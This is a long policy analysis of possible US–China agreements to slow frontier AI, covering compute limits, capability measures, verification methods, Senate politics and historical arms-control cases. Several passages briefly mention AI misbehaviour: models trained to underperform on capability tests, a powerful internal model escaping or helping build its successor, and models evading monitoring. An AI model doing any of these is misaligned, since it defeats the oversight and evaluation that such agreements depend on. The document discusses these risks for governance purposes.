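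Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They admit that leaders might suspect a secret project and have to consider ending the agreement themselves. Because the draft leaves existing chips intact, a country that withdrew openly could resume training quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories might lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but it would also deprive everyone of the AI they already use. A notice period would help more if inspectors stayed in the data centres until it ended.

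*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cautions that its authors are not experts in international law. They expect governments to spread the provisions over several treaties. One advantage is that an agreement on counting chips could take effect while negotiators were still arguing about research.

### What a computing limit misses

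In early December 2026, Anthropic published figures that make computing limits look less reliable. It trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said these included some models that had advanced the frontier. He said much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, though computing power still mattered a great deal (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

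*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power. If modest clusters can train powerful models, inspectors have to find many more clusters. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's best models having used more than 10²⁶.

The figures hurt some proposals more than others, because the proposed limits differ by a factor of 100.

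| Proposal | Limit in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | 10²⁵ | Pause until a federal review process exists |
| Anthropic's advice since June 2026 | 10²⁵ | Regulation of large developers |
| California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI | 10²⁶ | Regulation of large developers |

A treaty that covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. McCandlish said that relying on that threshold had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. MIRI's limit would have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations.

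But that margin would shrink. If the computing needed falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and one that takes 10²⁵ today would take 10²⁴ in about two years. If it falls to a tenth each year, those times drop to two years and one year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. A limit on computing without a limit on research might therefore remain effective for about four years.

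AI systems have also started to do some AI research. McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs do not get much bigger. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once AI could do a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Their draft places few limits on how people use models, so it may need revising before anyone signs it.

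### Measuring the model instead

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that companies should share a measure called loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A lower loss is better, and OpenAI's fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its recent models. Companies could agree not to go below a given loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their systems.

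In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. His main objection is that companies now improve models a great deal through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that leaves pretraining loss unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

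Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors who work inside the companies. He also wants companies to wait before using a new model to build its successor.

Limits based on capability tests make sense as rules for one country's companies, but a rival government would find them much harder to check than a count of chips. A company could submit a weak model for testing and hide a strong one, or train a model to do badly on the test. A binding agreement would probably need a low computing limit, which inspectors can check from outside, and capability tests for models below it. It would also need a joint technical body with the power to change the limits. The INF Treaty's commission had to keep amending its inspection arrangements, and an AI commission would have more of this work to do.

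### How each side could check

Verification research offers several methods, at very different stages.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Undeclared data centres | Feasible for new chips, but existing ones would take a long search |
| Inspectors in data centres | Whether chips are training models or only running them | Possible with constant physical access |
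| Records of computing work | How much computing goes into making models more capable | Researchers have worked out a scheme for companies, but not for rival states |
| Monitoring devices in or on chips | Banned uses, with fewer inspectors | Early development |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and banned research | Available now, but unreliable |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a scheme for records. A company would log every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours, the user, the model and the data. It would then sort the jobs into work that makes models more capable and everything else, such as serving customers or safety research. An independent auditor would check the log, and the company would publish the share of its computing used for each category. In one example, a limit reduces the share used for capabilities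 from 66 percent to 20 percent.

Dean and Larsen think companies could fool the basic version of this, but that extra measures would let auditors keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all its computing, a company with a 15 percent cap might actually be using 21 percent. That would be tolerable for a rule meant to slow everyone down, but not for a ban.

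Deciding which work counts as capabilities research would also cause arguments. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that companies could not escape by renaming projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. American and Chinese auditors would have to agree on how to classify thousands of cases, and experts from the two countries have already failed to agree on what "loss of control" means.

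Monitoring devices could eventually do some of this automatically. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could one day combine security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them and methods that rely on people, so that no single failure would hide a violation. But developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Scher and colleagues agree that remote checks are immature, and note that an owner could decline to update a chip's software. They would begin with on-site inspectors.

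Whistleblowers would be less useful to the US than to China for detecting violations, because an American engineer could tell a newspaper about a secret training run, while a Chinese engineer who did so might go to prison for espionage. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 17 years under the Biological Weapons Convention before an insider defected.

### Inspection and secrecy

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals often fail to agree on a limit that would benefit both. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government win a war or a race. If detecting cheating requires more openness than a government will tolerate, there is no deal. In 1987, the same worry about what inspectors might learn led Washington to drop its demand to inspect any suspicious Soviet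 site.

AI companies already limit what inspectors they chose themselves can publish. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report before publication. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic would be unlikely to show a Chinese official more than it shows the American public.

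Some checks reveal much less than others. A chip count reveals nothing about how a company trains its models, although a rival's air force and hackers could use it to learn where the data centres are. An inspector who only confirms that a data centre is running existing models learns a bit more. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose contain details of experiments and training data that a competitor would want. The armed forces and intelligence agencies may also rent computing from the same companies, and neither country would let the other's inspectors look at that work.

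As the leader in AI, the US has more to lose from inspections. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory could learn methods that Chinese companies lack, while American inspectors in China would mostly learn how far behind China was. The US might therefore accept chip counts but insist that any closer monitoring use sealed devices that both sides had examined and that report only a yes or no. Such devices are suited to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe because they could detect cheating while revealing little else, but they are among the least developed verification tools.

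### Two narrower agreements

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would be far shorter than MIRI's draft agreement. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima in 2024 already contains the main commitment. Negotiators would still have to settle whether software may sort warning data, recommend a response or pass on an order, which that sentence leaves open.

Neither country would open its nuclear command system to inspectors, so the ban would be almost impossible to verify. This matters less than it would for a limit on training, because a government that let software start a nuclear war would endanger itself. But a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might still want a system that could retaliate without them. Making the Lima promise binding would probably change little in a normal year, but it would give officers who opposed such a system a legal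 argument.

The other option is an agreement on testing before release, which would go further than the exchange of best practices that Bessent expected. Each government would require its companies to run agreed tests, for example on whether a model helps to make biological weapons, and would tell the other government whether the model had passed. The other government could repeat the tests after release. This would be easy with Chinese models that anyone can download, and possible with American models if their makers accept the Chinese testers as customers.

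The weak point of a testing agreement is what companies do before release. A laboratory can use a powerful model internally for months, during which the model might escape or help build its successor. Tests at the start of training or internal use would cover this period, but an outsider could not repeat them. A testing agreement would therefore protect well against careless releases but poorly against a secret race. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it is possible because it would require each side to reveal so little.

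### Whether the terms should be binding

Penalties are the best argument for binding terms. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a government that raced while the other held back got a payoff of 5 instead of 4. A penalty worth more than 1 would make restraint the better choice if the other side kept its word and inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be worth more than 2, and if they caught a fifth, more than 5. Better inspections therefore allow smaller penalties, which governments are more likely to impose. A written agreement could set penalties, such as an automatic stop to chip sales, in advance instead of leaving the decision to a president who wants a friendly summit.

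Binding terms would also have to apply to private companies. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to carry out a treaty limit, and that law might be more durable than the treaty. A later president could withdraw from the treaty without Congress but would need Congress to repeal the law.

Some people doubt that the US needs a deal. Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American models, so the gap might not close if American companies waited longer to release new models, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Cutting the computing that American companies use for research would shrink the US lead, but probably not eliminate it.

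This weakens the claim that neither country can leave the race without the other, at least for a few months. It doesn't support a long halt, because China can make its own discoveries and will have more reason to if American ones stop coming. On their blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They consider that too little and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, possibly MIRI's agreement.

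The pace of AI development is a more serious objection. START took nine years to negotiate, and a limit written for the models of 2026 could be useless by 2028. A treaty can avoid this by fixing the duties in its text and letting a commission set the numerical limits, as MIRI proposes. But many senators would hesitate to let a commission with half its seats held by China change what American companies may do. The R Street Institute's worry about cheating also applies here.

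### Washington after the midterms

Pressure for limits on AI grew quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than a treaty, which makes sense given the state of the monitoring devices.

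In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive said companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He wanted the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law for American companies (Amodei, 2026). Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

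Under Amodei's plan, regulators could block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

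Amodei's proposed law could become the American half of a treaty, although he did not propose one. China could adopt similar waiting periods and thresholds, and the two governments could then promise each other to keep them. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. This is close to the small, risky concession that Kydd's model supports, except that a company made it and Beijing cannot verify the delay.

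Trump is the main obstacle to a binding agreement. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. His government has asked the G20 not to govern AI. He is less hostile to voluntary measures. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to accept outside evaluators, much as he himself had suggested.

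According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will have 56 senators from January. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60, since several Republican senators also want rules. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which Wiblin expects to be very hard at the current level of public concern.

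A treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate, the same number needed there to override a veto, and so at least 11 Republicans. Congress cannot make a president negotiate, however large its majorities, so there will be no binding agreement with China before January 2029 unless Trump wants one. If he did, he would probably win Republican votes more easily than a Democratic president would.

Congress could still prepare for an agreement. Wiblin sees signs of very broad support for making companies report incidents to Congress, and a similar duty would help the incident channel with China. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Congress could also fund research on the monitoring devices that any later president would need before signing a serious limit.

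### Chinese views of binding limits

China's government says it favours international rules on AI, but it has been wary of limits that might keep it behind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers. A limit that left the American lead in place would conflict with both principles. China has taken much the same position on nuclear weapons, refusing to join disarmament talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

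Some of China's best-known computer scientists have endorsed firmer limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western colleagues in signing a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also wanted governments to register large training runs. Amodei's waiting period has a similar aim, so both sides might accept a limit on self-improvement more easily than a cap on computing.

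Policy scholars such as Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao want much narrower agreements than MIRI's draft, but the draft might suit China better than it seems to. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, since neither country could train anything near the frontier. They also suggest offering members access to computing for permitted uses, which could end the chip controls that Beijing resents. But foreign inspectors would enter Chinese data centres, and Chinese officials who already regard American safety proposals as a trap would see the register of chips as a list of targets.

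The US would find it hard to offer relief from export controls in return. Amodei wants to keep those controls and limit China's remote access to data centres, and Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to vote to tighten them. He thinks tighter controls would strengthen the US position in treaty talks. They could do so only if Congress let a president trade them away.

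## What large studies and the cases show about legal form

A binding limit on AI would take years to negotiate and probably need 67 votes in the Senate. That effort makes sense only if treaties change what governments do, and many seem not to. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined decades of research on the question. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. One of the researchers told Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

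Treaties on trade and finance reliably achieved what their members intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman concede that researchers have studied some of these treaties too little to judge them.

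### What enforcement and oversight add

Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to improve the results of treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This seems to count against relying on inspectors to make an AI agreement work, though the result pools very different treaties. Oversight of a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads governments' reports about themselves, which is much weaker than posting inspectors at the gates of a missile factory. Inspection also achieves little unless someone responds to what the inspectors find.

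Trade agreements may work because their members can easily punish each other. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exchange concessions, so each has something to lose if it breaks its word. Governments gain nothing comparable from each other's compliance with a human rights treaty. They do care a great deal whether others disarm, which is why disarmament treaties need independent inspection. A limit on AI would resemble a trade agreement in that the US could answer Chinese cheating by resuming its own training, as a country answers a tariff with a tariff. As with disarmament, though, the US would first have to find out that China had cheated.

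Hoffman reports in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, that studies found the largest treaty effects when they looked at signature, much smaller ones at ratification and none when the treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the law does later. If so, a summit might achieve some of the same effect without a treaty. But the figures would look the same if governments changed their policies for their own reasons and then signed.

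The review also left out bilateral agreements. Smaller groups of negotiators tended to produce more effective treaties, which is mildly encouraging for a US–China deal. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* found that bilateral defence agreements led to more cooperation when the two countries had many partners in common, but the US and China have few.

### Signing what they would have done anyway

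Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which commits them not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. But much of that difference may have existed before countries accepted the article, as von Stein argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Countries chose whether to accept it, so comparing those that did with those that did not reveals little about the effect of the commitment itself.

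The IMF encouraged countries to accept Article VIII once they had lifted most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before acceptance. After correcting for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein found that signatories were 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after lifting restrictions, but the difference almost disappeared after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because the effort of qualifying keeps out governments that would not comply.

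Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and restrain them. A government that plans to sign may change its policies early to make sure it can comply, and the treaty then deserves some credit for those earlier changes. They also reran von Stein's model without its correction for hidden differences. The estimated effect a year after a country's last restriction was about 16 points, compared with 13 with the correction, so most of the gap between 27 and 13 came from other statistical choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country last had restrictions.

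Simmons and Hopkins then paired signatories with similar countries that had not signed. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, but the margin of error allowed for anything from 4 to 43 points. Simmons and Hopkins could match only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, and matching cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured. Both sides in this dispute accept that governments that sign already differ from those that do not. Both also find some restraint in the first year, but they disagree about how strong it is and how quickly it fades.

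Each government would learn something about the other from a treaty, even one that only screened out countries unlikely to comply. If 67 senators approved a limit on AI, Beijing would learn that the limit had support in both parties and might survive the next election. Washington would learn much less from a vote by China's Standing Committee, which approves treaties almost automatically.

### Easy promises and hard ones

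By the early 1990s, several scholars had concluded that governments mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that governments choose which treaties to sign and may avoid those that would be hard to keep. They gave the example of a school board member who counts mistakes at school concerts to learn whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She finds no more mistakes in her district than in one that made no cuts, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

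Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes governments act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs heavier penalties. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if cheating would bring two rounds of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

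Many well-known treaties are shallow by this measure. SALT II allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what both had planned. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol before they had ratified it. When governments wanted deeper commitments on trade, they also made punishment easier. Members used sanctions only once under the trade rules that preceded the WTO, whereas the WTO authorises retaliation almost automatically.

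The INF Treaty is harder to explain, because it required deep cuts but set no penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that the treaty may have demanded less than it seemed to. They may be right, but one could use the same argument to dismiss almost any successful treaty.

Their account of the Washington Naval Treaty is more convincing. The treaty was ambitious and had no enforcement, and several navies cheated. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, above their limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent heavier than Japan had announced. Foreign navies could not easily check a ship's weight, though battleships may have been hard to hide.

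By this reasoning, if the US and China keep their 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, which suited both anyway, that will be weak evidence that they would keep a cap on AI training.

### Why governments choose informal agreements

A treaty makes a promise more believable because it visibly stakes a country's reputation on keeping it. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) explains that governments choose informal agreements when they would rather not stake their reputation in this way. They may also be in a hurry, want secrecy, expect trouble with ratification or think they will need to change the terms. Informal agreements can deal with major issues, as when the US and the Soviet Union used one to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

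The US now relies heavily on non-binding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) draws on a collection of more than 3,000 of them, obtained partly by requesting records from over 20 federal agencies. Even in this incomplete collection, non-binding agreements had begun to outnumber binding ones by 2016. Binding executive agreements fell from an average of 257 a year under Bill Clinton to 148 under Barack Obama. When a congressional committee asked in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

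Most of the growth comes from routine work. Bradley and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala on how government agencies use memoranda to organise cooperation with their counterparts abroad. A Federal Trade Commission official told the researchers that the State Department's review of such a memorandum might amount to changing "shall" to "intend to".

Many non-binding agreements look like treaties. About 65 percent of the formal ones include terms for ending the agreement or withdrawing from it, and 24 percent refer to settling disputes. An AI incident channel could therefore have definitions, deadlines and a yearly review without creating a legal obligation. Breaking a non-binding agreement can also have severe consequences. The 2020 US agreement with the Taliban did not legally oblige the US to leave Afghanistan, but Joe Biden said the Taliban would probably have attacked American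 troops if they had stayed past the deadline.

The popularity of informal agreements doesn't show that they work. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad. Most of the people interviewed in four rich countries saw no significant change in policy as a result, after 11 months or after four years. Hoffman and colleagues found that many treaties fail, but their review did not compare treaties with informal agreements. Because informal agreements may fail just as often, the finding is a weak argument for replacing treaties with them.

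### The cases side by side

The historical cases allow a rough comparison.

| Case | Legal form | Verification | Own interest in complying | Cost of the signal | Outcome | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Binding | Ships easy to count, hard to weigh | Strong at first, gone in Japan by 1934 | High | No battleship race for over a decade | Japan left with two years' notice |
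| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Binding | None needed | Strong | Low | Leaders used it in crises | No end; both sides kept upgrading it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Binding | None | Strong in the US, absent in Moscow | Low | Huge secret Soviet programme | Still in force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Binding | Crews saw violations themselves | Strong | Low | Fewer incidents, by an uncertain amount | Outlasted the Soviet Union |
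| SALT II promises, 1980 | Political commitments | Satellites | Moderate | Low until 1986 | Both sides stayed near most limits | The US stopped in 1986 |
| Geneva statement, 1985 | Political commitment | None | Strong | Low | Arms cuts followed, mainly for other reasons | Leaders still repeat it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Binding | Inspectors until 2001 | Strong at first, later weak in Russia | High | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles | The US left in 2019 |
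| Tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Political commitments | None | Strong | Moderate | About 17,000 weapons left service | Russia partly reversed them in 2023 |
| US–China military channels, 1998–2015 | Mixed | None | Weak in China | Low | China often did not answer | China suspended several dialogues in 2022 |
| New START, 2010 | Binding until 2026, then a Russian promise | Inspectors until 2020, later mainly satellites | Moderate | Moderate | Both sides stayed near the limits | The treaty expired; Russia's promise continues |
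| Climate targets, 2014 | Political commitments | Public statistics | Strong in China, divided in the US | Moderate | Helped the Paris Agreement | The US withdrew twice |
| Cyber theft promise, 2015 | Political commitment | Partial | Weak in China | Low for the US, moderate for China | Less hacking for about two years | Broke down by 2018 |

Twelve cases are too few to settle much, and most of these are famous, so the table leaves out talks that collapsed quietly and dull agreements that worked. The US took part in all twelve, and most concern weapons. The cases are also not independent, since the same two leaders produced the Geneva statement and the INF Treaty.

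The entries on each side's own interest are the least reliable, because historians partly infer what a government wanted from what it later did. Even legal form can be disputed. Lipson writes that international lawyers would see the American promise not to "undercut" SALT II as a clear commitment, although its status in domestic politics was uncertain.

### Legal form compared with verification

Five of the six agreements that began as binding worked fairly well for a decade or more. In four of those five, each side could also see much of what the other was doing, so the count alone cannot show whether the binding form or the visibility helped.

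The cases that were either binding or verifiable, but not both, are more useful. The Biological Weapons Convention was binding but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ignored it. The SALT II promises were not treaty obligations, but satellites could check most of them, and both countries largely kept them. These cases suggest that verification matters more than legal form.

Other cases suggest that this is not a general rule. The 1991 cuts were neither legally binding nor verified, yet they removed more weapons than the INF Treaty did. Russia also seems to have stayed close to New START's limits after inspections stopped. In both cases the governments had little to gain by cheating. Governments' own interests explain more of the outcomes in the table than legal form or verification, though the cyber promise is a partial exception because of the threat of sanctions.

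Some of the success credited to verification may also come from states already wanting what the agreement required. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors in 1986 and 1987, when Gorbachev had come to want arms cuts, much as IMF members signed Article VIII after they had begun to lift restrictions. An American negotiator could therefore test China's interest by asking early for modest inspections of AI data centres. Acceptance would be encouraging, but refusal would not prove that China meant to cheat, since it also has secrets to protect.

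### Whether promises outlast the leaders who made them

The SALT II promises survived several changes of leader, and most of the 1991 cuts have lasted for decades. Later leaders could keep them with little effort, by leaving dismantled weapons dismantled or scrapping submarines that were due to retire anyway. The Geneva sentence has survived for over 40 years, probably because repeating it requires no further action.

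Promises that need continuing effort have done worse. The cyber promise broke down under Trump, and American climate policy has changed with each new president since Obama. A limit on AI training would also need continuing effort, because companies would have to turn down profitable work every year.

The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 is a counterexample. Richard Nixon's government and China used this non-binding text to set out principles for their relations. Bradley and colleagues say it paved the way for full diplomatic relations under Jimmy Carter. Both countries' leaders had changed by then, but their successors still wanted closer ties, partly because both countries feared the Soviet Union. A 1982 communiqué was less successful. The US promised to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, but it still sells arms there today.

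Treaties do not reliably survive a change of leader either, as the American exits from the INF Treaty and the Paris Agreement show. They do delay an exit, by six months for the INF Treaty and by more than three years for the first withdrawal from Paris. Governments have used this time poorly, but in AI even a short warning could be valuable if the other country were ready to act on it.

### Whether promises lead to treaties or replace them

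Treaties followed the Geneva statement of 1985 and the climate announcement of 2014. In both texts the leaders said they wanted a further agreement, and their officials were already negotiating one. This may be why the statements were first steps toward treaties rather than substitutes for them, but it doesn't always lead to a treaty, as the failed 1997 plan for one on tactical nuclear weapons shows.

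The 1991 cuts are the best evidence that a promise can make a treaty harder to reach, because they left Russia with little reason to negotiate over its remaining weapons. Even so, waiting for a treaty would probably have been worse than making the cuts without one.

Across American diplomacy, non-binding agreements have become more common as binding ones have declined. Non-binding agreements may be displacing treaties, but Kerry's answer to Congress suggests that presidents use them because they cannot get treaties through the Senate. If so, giving up non-binding agreements would not produce more treaties.

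The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 never became a treaty, but dissidents in the Soviet bloc used it to press their governments, and a permanent security organisation grew out of it. The US–China AI Dialogue could also become a lasting institution without a treaty. That would take more than summit statements, and Trump and Xi have not yet said that a written agreement should follow.
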